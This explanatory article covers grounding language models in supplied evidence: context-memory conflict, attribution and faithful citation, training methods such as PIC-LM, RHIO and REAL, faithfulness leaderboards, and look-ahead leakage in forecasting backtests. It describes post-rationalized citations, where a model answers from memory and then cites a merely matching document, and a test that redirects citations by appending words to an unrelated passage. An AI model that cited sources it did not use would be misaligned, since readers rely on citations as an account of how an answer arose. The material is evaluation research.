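# Keeping language models to supplied evidence: sources, citations and the time order of causes

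## What it means to keep a model to supplied evidence

A language model can answer a question from what it learned in training or from text that comes with the question. Training on a very large body of text stores many facts in the model's numerical weights, and the model can later produce them without a document at hand. Researchers mostly call this store parametric knowledge; a plainer name is *model memory*. The text that comes with the question might be a contract, a handful of search results or a day of server logs. When a user gives a model documents, records or measurements for a task and tells it to rely on them, they are its *supplied evidence*. Keeping a model to supplied evidence means getting answers that rest on that material and being able to check that they do.

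Many systems supply the evidence by retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search program selects the few passages in a collection that best match the question, and the system puts them into the model's input before the model writes its answer. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which presented the method as a hybrid of memory inside the model and memory outside it. People can read and correct the outside memory, and replace it as the world changes. But the model can still draw on its inside memory when it answers.

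### When memory and text disagree

A language model can answer a question from the text in its prompt or from its memory of training. Suppose a prompt falsely states that the capital of Poland is London, then asks for the capital of Poland. The model will answer London if it relies on the prompt and Warsaw if it relies on memory. This clash is usually called context-memory conflict, including in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026).

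Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran this test on 31 models in *Memory vs. Context?*, using capitals and five other kinds of fact. On average, the models gave the memorised answer in 30 percent of cases for capitals, 58 percent for official languages and 7 percent for company headquarters. A low rate can also mean that a model has no memorised answer to give. GPT-2 and the smaller models of another early family recalled no book authors, even when no text conflicted with the facts. Larger models relied on memory more, though there were big differences between families. Changing only the wording of the question shifted the share of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points in one model, Qwen3-14B, so it is hard to treat reliance on memory as a fixed trait of a model.

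Those were open models of at most 32 billion parameters, and stronger ones do better, at least in the easy case. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent. In a second set-up, the model had already given its own answer when the false sentence was presented as a new source that disagreed. The rates fell to 85.1 and 84.0 percent, and the better known the fact, the more often the model kept its first answer. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because the questions were one-line trivia and the work is a single-author preprint. Still, they suggest that most failures no longer occur when a model is given a single document and a short question.

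Long answers are harder. He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, handed models a list of short statements and asked for a longer text, such as a summary, that could leave some of them out but could add nothing. Even the best models kept to the list in no more than 70 percent of their outputs. (The strongest ones in that test were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded, so the number has aged.)

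A model should keep to supplied evidence only when the user has decided to trust that evidence. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that models also need to withstand prompt injection, where somebody slips false or hostile text into the input.

### Four questions about one claim

People who ask whether an answer is "grounded" may mean any of four questions, and an answer can pass on one and fail on another. These questions are easiest to apply to a single *claim*, meaning one statement in an answer that a reader can check by itself. He et al. also choose units of about this size, because a whole sentence can mix supported and unsupported material, while a smaller fragment often lacks the context needed to judge it.

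*Is the claim true?* This concerns the world. Warsaw is the capital of Poland whatever anyone has put into the input.

*Does the evidence support it?* Only the supplied text counts. The doctored text supports the false answer, "London", and not the true one, "Warsaw". He and colleagues built a test set to separate support from truth. They swapped the names in biographies of famous people, so that one list of input statements credits Oscar Wilde with the discovery of quantum mechanics. A model that writes up the list as instructed makes no mistake by this measure, even though what it writes about Wilde is false.

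*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a precise definition of support, which it calls being *attributable to identified sources*. A statement *s*, read as of a time *t*, is attributable to a set of passages *P* that the system provides with it if an ordinary listener would, at a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The passages need not contain the statement word for word. In the paper's running example, a paragraph says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and released his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, in November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out is attributable to that paragraph, because a listener can work out his age by subtraction.

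On its own, the sentence "He was 25 years old" can't be checked against a source, because readers can't tell who "he" is or when he was 25. They first have to use the surrounding conversation to turn it into a sentence that makes sense by itself. Rashkin and colleagues therefore asked human raters to judge first, before seeing the source, whether they could understand the statement, and then whether the source supported all of it. A statement failed if even one detail was unsupported.

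Some cases are still arguable. Suppose a passage gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know from elsewhere that these three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of the definition. They take the source as the reference and leave its quality to a separate judgement. A shorter definition for everyday use is that a passage *supports* a claim if a careful reader of that passage alone would accept the claim.

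The supplied documents can support a model's answer even when the model cites the wrong ones. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) gives the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A reader needs both to verify the date. If the model gives the right date but cites some other document instead of the one about the capital, only the citation is at fault. If the model answers "1960", which no combination of the documents supports, the response itself is unsupported, and changing the citations would not fix it. The paper treats these as two separate failures, of citation and of response, which earlier work had not distinguished.

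A model can cite a document that supports its answer without having used that document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has a document reading "The capital of Germany is Berlin". Asked for the capital, the model answers Berlin and cites the document. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have answered from memory and then attached the document because the words matched. The paper calls the second case *post-rationalization* and notes that the output is identical in both. It defines a *faithful citation* as one that points to a document that was in the model's input, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Reading the answer and the document therefore can't show whether the model used the document. Testing that requires changing the input and observing the effect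 on the output.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested a small open model. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in the input. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, this method worked on roughly one in seven cited sentences.

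*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes *corroborative* attribution, which means finding sources that support a claim, from *contributive* attribution, which means finding sources that shaped the output.

The contributive side, whether the model actually used the passage it cites, can matter even to a reader who only wants to check that the passage supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues argue that in law or medicine the documents are complex and checking them is itself uncertain, so the reader also relies on the citation as an account of how the answer came about. A more practical reason is that a model that took the right answer from memory may well give the same answer after the document has changed.

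### Event time and record time

A record of an event has two times, unlike a record of a lasting fact such as the capital of Poland. *Event time* is when the event happened. *Record time* is when a person or a machine wrote or published the document that reports it.

Database designers settled on a similar pair long ago. Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues (1998), in *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts*, define the *valid time* of a fact as the time when the fact is true in the reality that the database models, and its *transaction time* as the time when the fact is current in the database and users can retrieve it. Valid time may lie in the future, as with a forecast. Transaction time cannot, and nobody can change a past one. (It is also a stretch of time, from storage to deletion, so record time corresponds to its beginning.)

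Two rules rest on the pair. The *order rule* compares event times: a cited cause must have begun before the effect that it supposedly explains. The *cut-off rule* looks at record times: a user sets a *cut-off date*, and no document with a later record time may serve as evidence. Written out:

- order rule: start of cause < start of effect
- cut-off rule: record time of document ≤ cut-off date

The order rule applies to any causal explanation, but the cut-off rule is for questions about what somebody could have known at a given moment, as when a researcher tests a model's forecasts on past events. Someone who wants the best account of an event does not need an early cut-off, and will often do better with documents written well afterwards.

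In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince (2025) traces the failure of Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic for other companies' websites, to a change in database permissions at 11:05. The change doubled the size of a configuration file that was then sent to every machine in the network, where it exceeded the software's size limit and crashed it. The post's timeline puts the first customer errors at 11:28, but its opening sentence gives 11:20 as the start of the failures, so event times taken from documents can disagree. During the outage, the engineers suspected an attack because the system kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault, and the company's status page, hosted elsewhere, happened to go down as well. In the incident chat, they worried that a recent series of attacks was continuing. The post, written after the repairs, corrected the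 cause suggested in those earlier messages. Its record time is later than theirs, but the cause it identifies, at 11:05, came before the first errors by either of the post's start times.

### A constructed incident

The following invented case is simpler. Orders in a web shop become slow at 12:17, and someone asks a model why. The shop keeps frequently needed data in a cache, a fast store in a server's working memory. The server sometimes runs a background save, which copies that memory to disk. The supplied evidence consists of six records.

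| Record | Record time | Content | Event time of the matter reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 11:58 | Deployment log: a change to the cache's memory limit | 11:58 |
| R2 | 12:15 | Memory alarm on the cache server | 12:15 |
| R3 | 12:17 | Order response times triple | 12:17 |
| R4 | 12:20 | A background save starts on the cache server | 12:20 |
| R5 | 12:31 | An engineer writes in chat that the save is to blame | 12:20 (the save) |
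| R6 | 09:00 next day | A review reports a replay test in which the 11:58 change filled the memory and slowed orders | 11:58 (the change) |

The two times are the same in R1 to R4, because machines wrote the entries as things happened. They differ in R5 and R6, where people describe earlier events.

The background save did not cause the slowdown, since it began at 12:20 and orders had been slow since 12:17. A model could still blame the save. Copying a server's memory to disk takes work, so the explanation is plausible, and the model's memory may well contain similar ones. R5 also gives this explanation. Suppose the model writes that the save slowed the orders, and cites R5. The claim has support, because "According to R5, the save is to blame" is a correct sentence. The citation points to the supporting passage, and the model may really have used it. Checks on sources alone would therefore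 let the false claim through, so the order rule is needed to stop it.

The change in R1 came nineteen minutes before the slowdown, so it passes the order rule. The timing alone is weak evidence that the change caused the slowdown, because many other things could have happened in those nineteen minutes. The memory alarm in R2 is consistent with that cause, but the strongest evidence is R6, where a test reproduced both the full memory and the slow orders.

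A model that applied the order rule to record times would reject R6, the best evidence in the set, because it was written almost 21 hours after the slowdown began. The opposite mistake is to apply the cut-off rule to event times, which would keep R6 because the change it describes happened at 11:58. If the question is what the engineers could have known at 12:35 that day, R6 must be excluded, while R1 to R5 remain, including the mistaken chat message. On those five records, the order rule still excludes the save, and the 11:58 change is a possible cause because its timing fits, though no test in them supports it.

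## Restricting a model to the sources it is given

The simplest way to restrict a model to the six incident records is to tell it, in one sentence, to use nothing else. Taking away its web search and other tools is stricter, and rewriting the records as a numbered list of short statements is stricter still. The most demanding option is to train a model to favour supplied text over its memory. People can combine these measures, but none of them has yet kept memory out of a model's answers entirely.

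### Instructions and tools

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of public tests from Google. A typical instruction is "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context." Vectara, which sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, uses a stricter prompt in its own test. The model must not use internal knowledge or infer anything, and if the text is missing or insufficient, it must reply with the sentence "I am unable to summarize this text."

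A model that strictly followed Vectara's rule against inference could not write that the change to the cache's memory limit came nineteen minutes before the slow orders, because the interval is not in any record. An instruction for incident reports would have to allow simple arithmetic and the comparison of times.

A bigger weakness is that a model given an instruction can still draw on every fact it has memorised. Both tests include their instruction with every task, and many leading models still added unsupported material in more than a tenth of their answers. Neither test runs the same tasks without the instruction, so the scores can't show how much it helps.

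Removing web search keeps new text out of the input, including pages published after a chosen date, but the model still has a good deal of knowledge from training. In another part of the Google tests, models answered 2,104 difficult factual questions without tools. Cheng and colleagues had already discarded every question that any of five strong open models got right, yet Gemini 3 Pro still answered 76.4 percent correctly.

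Without tools, a model also can't fetch a record that nobody thought to supply. The incident records contain nothing between the memory alarm at 12:15 and the slow orders at 12:17. A model can only report this gap unless it has access to the server and can read the logs for those two minutes.

### A list of short statements

He and colleagues, whose test includes the biographies with swapped names, reduce the evidence before the model sees it. In their task, Precise Information Control, the model gets an instruction and a list of short statements, each clear enough to check without the others. For the incident, the list might begin:

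1. At 11:58, a deployment changed the cache's memory limit.
2. At 12:15, the cache server raised a memory alarm.

The chat message in R5 needs more care. He and colleagues require a list that has no duplicates or contradictions and contains enough information to carry out the instruction. If somebody shortens R5 to "The background save slowed the orders", the list contradicts the review in R6 and no longer shows that this was one engineer's opinion. "At 12:31, an engineer wrote that the background save was to blame" avoids both problems. Preparing the list therefore takes most of the effort in this method. The method can also fail at this step, because the person or program that writes the list may drop a qualification or leave out the one statement that matters.

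The task has two settings. In the *full* setting, the answer must contain every statement on the list and nothing else, as in rewriting a text in another style. The *partial* setting allows omissions but no additions, which suits a summary. The test set, PIC-Bench, has about 1,200 examples in eight tasks. The last column of the table gives the share of GPT-4o's answers with no errors under the setting's rules.

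| Task | Setting | What the model writes | Average number of statements supplied | GPT-4o answers without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityBios | full | a biography | 50.5 | 7.7% |
| PopBios-P | full | a biography of a famous person | 20.1 | 27.0% |
| PopBios-CF | full | the same, with the names swapped | 20.1 | 0.9% |
| AskHistorians | full | an answer to a history question | 19.2 | 37.3% |
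| ELI5 | full | a simple explanation of a complex topic | 12.5 | 47.3% |
| ExpertQA | full | an answer to a specialist's question | 13.5 | 47.4% |
| FACTS | partial | an answer based on a long document | 63.5 | 51.3% |
| XSum | partial | a summary of a BBC news article | 30.6 | 84.0% |

To count the errors, one language model breaks the answer into statements and another checks whether each has the same meaning as a statement on the list. *Precision* is the share of the answer's statements that match the list, and *recall* is the share of the list that appears in the answer. If the list has ten statements and eight of the answer's nine statements match, precision is 8/9 and recall is 8/10. The full setting combines them in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.84 here. The partial setting uses only precision.

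This standard is stricter than requiring the sources to support a claim. George Harrison's age, which a reader can work out from two dates, would count as an addition because it doesn't have the same meaning as either date.

The partial setting shows most clearly how often models add unsupported statements. GPT-4o added at least one in 32 percent of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 35 percent. About one in ten of GPT-4o's statements lacked support. In the full setting, even GPT-4o got only 28 percent of answers exactly right. He and colleagues call the other 72 percent hallucinated, but they count omissions as hallucinations too, so that figure doesn't show how many answers contained an invention. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, did about as well at 32 billion parameters as ordinary models a quarter of that size.

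Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored an F1 of 1 percent on the swapped biographies, mostly because it refused to write them. The test counts a refusal as a failure, although it adds no false statements.

### Training a model to favour the given text

He and colleagues also trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to keep to its list of statements. They first fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples that paired lists with answers that stuck to them closely. They then deleted some statements at random from each list and had the model write a new answer from what remained.

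This produced two lists and two answers. The original answer is better given the full list, but the new answer is better given the shortened list, because the original contains statements that the shortened list doesn't support. The second round of training raised the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. For each example, He and colleagues used only one of the two lists. They chose it by comparing how probable the two answers were given the instruction alone, to avoid rewarding answers that contained too little to be useful.

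Training raised the model's average F1 in the full setting from 69.1 to 91.0 percent and its average precision in the partial setting from 73.6 to 93.3 percent. The trained model, PIC-LM, scored slightly above GPT-4o on both averages, but only 53 percent of its answers in the partial setting contained no additions, compared with 68 percent for GPT-4o.

A model could get a perfect score by copying out the list. He and colleagues therefore had a model judge (a language model that grades another's output against written criteria) rate how well the answers followed the instruction, on a scale from 1 to 5. Copied lists averaged 2.01, the original model's answers 3.75 and PIC-LM's 3.92. The gains also extended to ordinary retrieval. On ambiguous questions with passages from Wikipedia, the share of correct short answers included in the model's response rose from 52.5 to 61.5 percent. *Context-aware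 decoding*, which needs no training and favours words that become more likely when the evidence is present, reached 56.2 percent on the same base model.

The training raised the F1 score on the swapped biographies from 23.7 to 81.0 percent, as intended. But a model that credits Oscar Wilde with quantum mechanics because it read that in a list will presumably also repeat a falsehood that somebody has planted.

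*Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents RHIO, a method that trains models on examples of their own typical mistakes. It relies on attention heads, the small components of a model that determine which earlier words influence the next one. Some, called *retrieval heads*, mainly copy information from the prompt. When Huang and colleagues switched off the 100 strongest retrieval heads in Llama-2-7B, the share of supported statements in its answers fell from 80.1 to 35.6 percent. Switching off other heads at random had no significant effect.

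The damaged model also made much the same kinds of errors as the intact one, so it is an easy source of realistic bad answers, and RHIO begins by collecting them. In one example, a document gives the area of Lake Kariba as 5,580 square kilometres and its storage capacity as 185 cubic kilometres. The model wrote "over 5,600" and "approximately 180" with its retrieval heads turned off.

RHIO then fine-tunes the intact model on both faithful and unfaithful answers. A control token, which is a special marker placed before each answer, labels it as faithful or unfaithful, so the model learns to produce either kind on request.

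When the model is in use, RHIO runs it with both markers and compares the results, which is known as *contrastive decoding*. Each possible next word gets a score *F* under the faithful marker and a score *U* under the unfaithful one. The model then chooses by the combined score

(1 + α) × *F* − α × *U*,

where α sets the strength of the correction. Huang and colleagues used 0.2. If two words both have an *F* of 2, but one has a *U* of 1 and the other a *U* of 3, their combined scores are 2.2 and 1.8. The correction pushes down the word that is typical of unfaithful answers. Scoring every word twice also takes extra computation.

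Huang and colleagues tested RHIO on GroundBench, which they compiled from five existing sets of questions that require paragraph-length answers: CLAPNQ, ExpertQA, HAGRID, ELI5-WebGPT and QuoteSum. They made sure the documents contained enough information to answer each question. To check each statement in the answers against the documents, they used an entailment model, which is trained to predict whether one text follows from another.

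| Model | Average share of supported statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on good answers only | 73.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, RHIO without contrastive decoding | 80.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, full RHIO | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on good answers only | 74.4% |
| Llama-2-13B, RHIO without contrastive decoding | 80.4% |
| Llama-2-13B, full RHIO | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o, with a prompt only | 82.3% |

The paper reports relative gains of 12.84 and 12.59 percent, which amount to 9.4 percentage points for both models. Most of that came from the training on bad answers. Human raters agreed that the larger RHIO model was about as faithful as GPT-4o, but rated its answers less complete, at 3.8 out of 5 against 4.2. On ELI5-WebGPT, RHIO also covered fewer of the points in the human-written answers than plain fine-tuning did (42.8 against 47.7 percent for the larger model), so some of the faithfulness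 may come from saying less. The Llama-2 models were already old in 2025, and newer models may gain less.

This kind of training requires access to the model's weights, so someone who uses a commercial model through a chat window is limited to the other measures.

### Two public leaderboards

FACTS Grounding is the part of the Google tests that covers supplied documents. It has 1,719 examples (Google DeepMind, 2024). People wrote requests about texts of up to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), or roughly 24,000 English words. Each request calls for a long answer on a subject such as finance, medicine or law, and comes with an instruction to use only the document.

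Several model judges grade each answer in two phases. They first decide whether the prompt supports everything in the answer that needs support. They then also mark as wrong any answer that doesn't properly address the request. Without the second phase, a model could score well by writing one safe sentence about each document.

In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 74.2 percent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9, GPT-5 with 69.6 and the newer Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1 percent and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2. Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on such rankings, reported second-hand in March 2026 that GPT-5.2 was leading with 76.17 percent. The best score on the first version of the benchmark, in December 2024, was 83.6 percent. Later scores are lower because Google changed the judges and their instructions, not because models got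 worse. The requests stayed the same.

The judges are also unreliable. Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges on 320 answers with known labels, using a measure that gives grounded and ungrounded answers equal weight. The best by that measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled 76 percent of the answers correctly. About four fifths of the answers were grounded, so a judge that approved everything would have been right slightly more often, but it would never have caught an ungrounded answer. The published margins of about two percentage points cover only sampling error, so small differences between models mean little.

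Vectara's leaderboard measures only whether a model's summary of an article is consistent with that article. Vectara's own detection model scores each summary's consistency from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which started in 2023. By late 2025, the best models had similar scores near the top, and Vectara replaced the test. The new one uses a different prompt and more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000. The articles are now up to 32,000 tokens long, and about half are difficult texts such as technical manuals.

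Hallucination rates rose sharply in the first results on the new articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, 3.3 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6 percent. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 percent. Rates were higher for longer and more difficult articles. A refusal doesn't count as a hallucination, so Vectara also publishes how often each model answered, and its list of the top 25 models includes only those that answered at least 95 percent of the time.

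Vectara sells the detector that does the grading. Tamber and colleagues, who include Vectara researchers, acknowledge the limits of current detectors. They built a second leaderboard that uses a model as the judge and gives it examples of errors marked by people.

On both leaderboards, Gemini 3 Pro did worse at keeping to a text than an older model from the same company, even though it had by far the best score on questions answered from memory. This is a good reason not to assume that the newest model is the safest choice for this kind of work, although two rankings with imperfect graders don't prove that more knowledge makes a model harder to restrict.

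### Deleting the decisive fact

FACTS Grounding and GroundBench use only questions that the documents can answer. A model can do well on them and still answer from memory when the documents don't answer the question. Detecting this requires a *removal test*, which deletes or alters a piece of evidence and checks whether the answer changes.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) introduced a procedure called Fact-Ablated Evaluation in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. A model receives a claim and a set of numbered sentences. It must say whether the sentences support the claim, refute it or don't give enough information, and cite the sentences it relied on. The procedure deletes the cited sentences and asks again, then deletes whatever the model cites next, and continues this way for four rounds.

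One of the claims is that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. Once the sentence supporting this is removed from the evidence, the right answer is "not enough information", even though the claim is still true and most models will have memorised it. Models often kept their original verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence or none at all.

The measures compare a model's accuracy before any deletion, *a*₀, with its accuracy after each round, *a*₁ to *a*₄:

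- immediate sensitivity = 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀
- end-state retention = 1 − *a*₄/*a*₀
- ideal offset = 1 − the average of *a*₁ to *a*₄

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the verdict the dataset labels correct for the full evidence. That verdict stays the same after each deletion, so a model that depends on the evidence should lose accuracy and score close to 100 percent on all three measures. The results on FEVER, a large set of claims about Wikipedia articles, were as follows.

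| Model | Accuracy with all the evidence | Immediate sensitivity | End-state retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 54.9% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 75.2% | 98.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2% | 67.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 43.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 10.8% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REAL | 95.7% | 99.1% | 99.99% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on memory than on the evidence. That seems too strong for Gemini and Qwen, which had dropped nearly all their correct verdicts by the fourth round. A model may also keep its verdict after the first round without relying on memory, since the remaining text can contain a second sentence that supports the claim. The measures also count a switch from "supported" to "refuted" as the same loss of accuracy as answering that the evidence is insufficient,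 so a high score doesn't guarantee that the model gave the right answer.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to 96.2 percent, but the model kept almost 90 percent of that accuracy after its evidence was removed. All its training examples had come with sufficient evidence, so it never learned to answer "not enough information". REAL, the training method that Deng and colleagues propose, shows the model each claim twice, once with the supporting sentences and once without them. When the sentences are missing, the correct output is "not enough information", with no citation.

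This can reduce accuracy somewhat. On a set of climate claims, the model reached 74.9 percent with REAL, compared with 84.8 percent when Deng and colleagues left out the examples with deleted evidence. The model may have learned to withhold a verdict even when the evidence was sufficient.

The incident allows the same test on a small scale. The question each time is why orders became slow at 12:17.

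| Records withheld | What the remaining records support |
|---|---|
| none | The 11:58 change caused the slowdown: a test reproduced it |
| R1 | The same, because R6 also reports the change |
| R6 | The 11:58 change is a possible cause, on timing alone |
| R1 and R6 | The cause is not established |

Withholding R1 alone would be a poor test, because the review in R6 contains the same fact and the model should still give the same answer. A removal test has to delete every record that would let a reader recover the decisive fact, and it is easy to miss one in a large set of documents.

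Without R1 and R6, the model still has the memory alarm, the slow orders, the background save and the engineer's message. A good answer would be: "These records do not establish the cause. The cache server raised a memory alarm at 12:15, two minutes before orders slowed. An engineer blamed the background save, but it started at 12:20, after the slowdown began. A log of earlier changes to the server, or a test that reproduces the problem, could identify the cause."

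This is more useful than a fixed refusal like the one in Vectara's prompt. Such a refusal is easy for a program to recognise, but it would leave out the alarm and the reason for ruling out the save. The fuller answer takes more work to check because each of its statements needs support.

A model might instead answer that somebody had recently changed the cache's memory limit. That answer would be correct but would still fail the test, because nothing in the four remaining records shows that anyone changed the limit. The model can't remember the incident, which was invented, but it may have learned from many real ones that such changes often cause trouble.

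## Keeping out information from after a cut-off date

A cut-off date matters when someone judges a past decision. Suppose an engineer at the web shop turned off background saves at 12:40 because of the chat message that named them as the cause. A fair review has to leave out R6, which was written later, even though the cause it reports passes the order rule. The earlier records gave the engineer a reason to doubt the message, but a reviewer who had read R6 might also blame the engineer for missing something nobody had tested yet.

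Forecasting tests need a cut-off for a different reason. The best way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have not happened and score the answers later, but this can take months or years. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual substitute, a *backtest*, in which researchers limit the system to what was available at some past date and ask about events whose outcomes are now known. Investors test trading signals on old news and prices in the same way. If later information gets into a backtest, the result has *look-ahead bias*. A trading signal tested with this bias looks profitable on past data, but *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) warns that the profits often collapse once trading moves past the period the model knows about.

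Information from after the cut-off date can get in if a search engine misdates a page, if someone edited a page after its stated date, or if the model learned the outcome during training.

### Web searches with a date filter

Most backtests that let a model search the web rely on the search engine's date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on 393 questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, with the cut-off for each set at the day the question opened. For each question, a model wrote 10 to 20 searches, which returned about 100 pages from Google and somewhat fewer from DuckDuckGo. A model judge rated each page from 0 (nothing useful from after the cut-off) to 4 (the answer itself).

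About a third of all pages contained information from after the cut-off date. The table shows the share of questions with at least one page at or above each level.

| Later information on the page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| On the topic, but no help with the answer | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| A weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Strong evidence | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

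The judge gave the same rating as human annotators on 76 percent of 134 test pages, and most disagreements were by one level. Even one leaking page among a hundred counts against a question here, so a forecaster that reads only the top few results would encounter fewer leaks.

El Lahib and colleagues also measured how much the leaks improve forecasts. They used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, each with at least one page that revealed the answer, and a model whose training had ended earlier. They scored its forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with an average of 73.5 clean pages, so legitimate evidence hardly helped it. With only the pages rated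 3 or 4, about five per question, it scored 0.108. A real system would get those pages mixed in with the clean ones, and most questions are less affected than these 93, so the typical gain from leaks is probably smaller.

Some pages carry the wrong date, so checking the printed date can miss later information. A search for pages from before November 2021 returned one marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.

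Other pages are dated correctly but contain material added later. A database of missile tests first appeared in 2017, and its editors were still adding launches in 2023. An article from 2016 was unchanged, but a box of related stories beside it reported a launch from December 2023. An omission can also reveal an answer. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answers the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

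Search rankings can also leak later information, even when every page predates the cut-off. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Google applies its present-day ranking to old pages, so the order of results reflects what people later found important.

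### Frozen collections and archived copies

One defence is to have a program read each page and discard any that mention later events, but it will miss some. Paleka and colleagues point out that a discarded page may have argued for the wrong outcome before it was updated. A forecaster at the time would have had to deal with that evidence, so removing the page makes the test too easy.

A *frozen collection*, a set of pages copied before the cut-off and not changed afterwards, is safer. It relies on the date of copying, which a page's owner can't alter, but somebody must have made the collection in time. El Lahib and colleagues describe a benchmark, Bench to the Future, that stored pages before its questions resolved but still ranked them using live Google results, so the ranking could leak later information. Ranking by simple word matching avoids this but gives worse search results.

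Where no such collection exists, a researcher can look in a web archive such as the Wayback Machine for the last copy of each page from before the cut-off. This excludes later edits but doesn't help with pages the archive never copied. El Lahib and colleagues did not test how well this method works.

Figures, like text, can include information from after the cut-off date, because they may have been revised. In 2002, Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and Paleka and colleagues note that many data services no longer show the original numbers. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia keeps old versions of economic series so that researchers can see what the published figures were on a given day.

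The web shop could make the same mistake with its own records. If someone opened an incident page at 12:25 and pasted the review into it the next morning, the page would still show 12:25 as its creation time, and a filter set to 12:40 would let R6 through. The shop would need the page's edit history, or an export made at 12:40.

### What the model remembers

Freezing the document collection at the cut-off date does not remove what the model learned about later events in training. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a large government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by about 318 percent the next day. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the price went up or down, with "unknown" as a third option. The model gave "up" a probability of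 about 0.9999. If it were shown the original headline and asked for a forecast, a correct answer would be weak evidence of how well it interprets news.

Gao and colleagues measure this by adding the model's probabilities of "up" and "down" for each company and date. A sum near 1 means the model gives one of these answers, and a sum near 0 means it doesn't recall one. The average sum was well above zero for the years covered by the training data and fell almost to zero right after the data ended in December 2023.

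They then tested whether this recall affects forecasts. For headlines from before the training cut-off, a reading one step more favourable was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. Each additional standard deviation of recall increased that difference by 0.067 percentage points, about a third of the basic effect. For headlines from 2024, recall made no significant difference.

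A vague memory can be enough to distort a test. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leaky forecast as a mixture:

*P* = (1 − *w*) × *H* + *w* × *Y*

*H* is the forecast the model would have made without remembering the outcome, *Y* is the outcome and *w* is the weight given to memory. Memory multiplies the forecast's distance from the outcome by 1 − *w*, and so multiplies the Brier score by (1 − *w*)². Suppose the model would have forecast 40 percent without memory and the event happens, for a score of 0.6², or 0.36. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70 percent, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

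Zhang and Stadie checked this by training two copies of one model on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents stated how events had turned out. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063. The formula predicted the gains fairly well, but overestimated them on the hardest questions.

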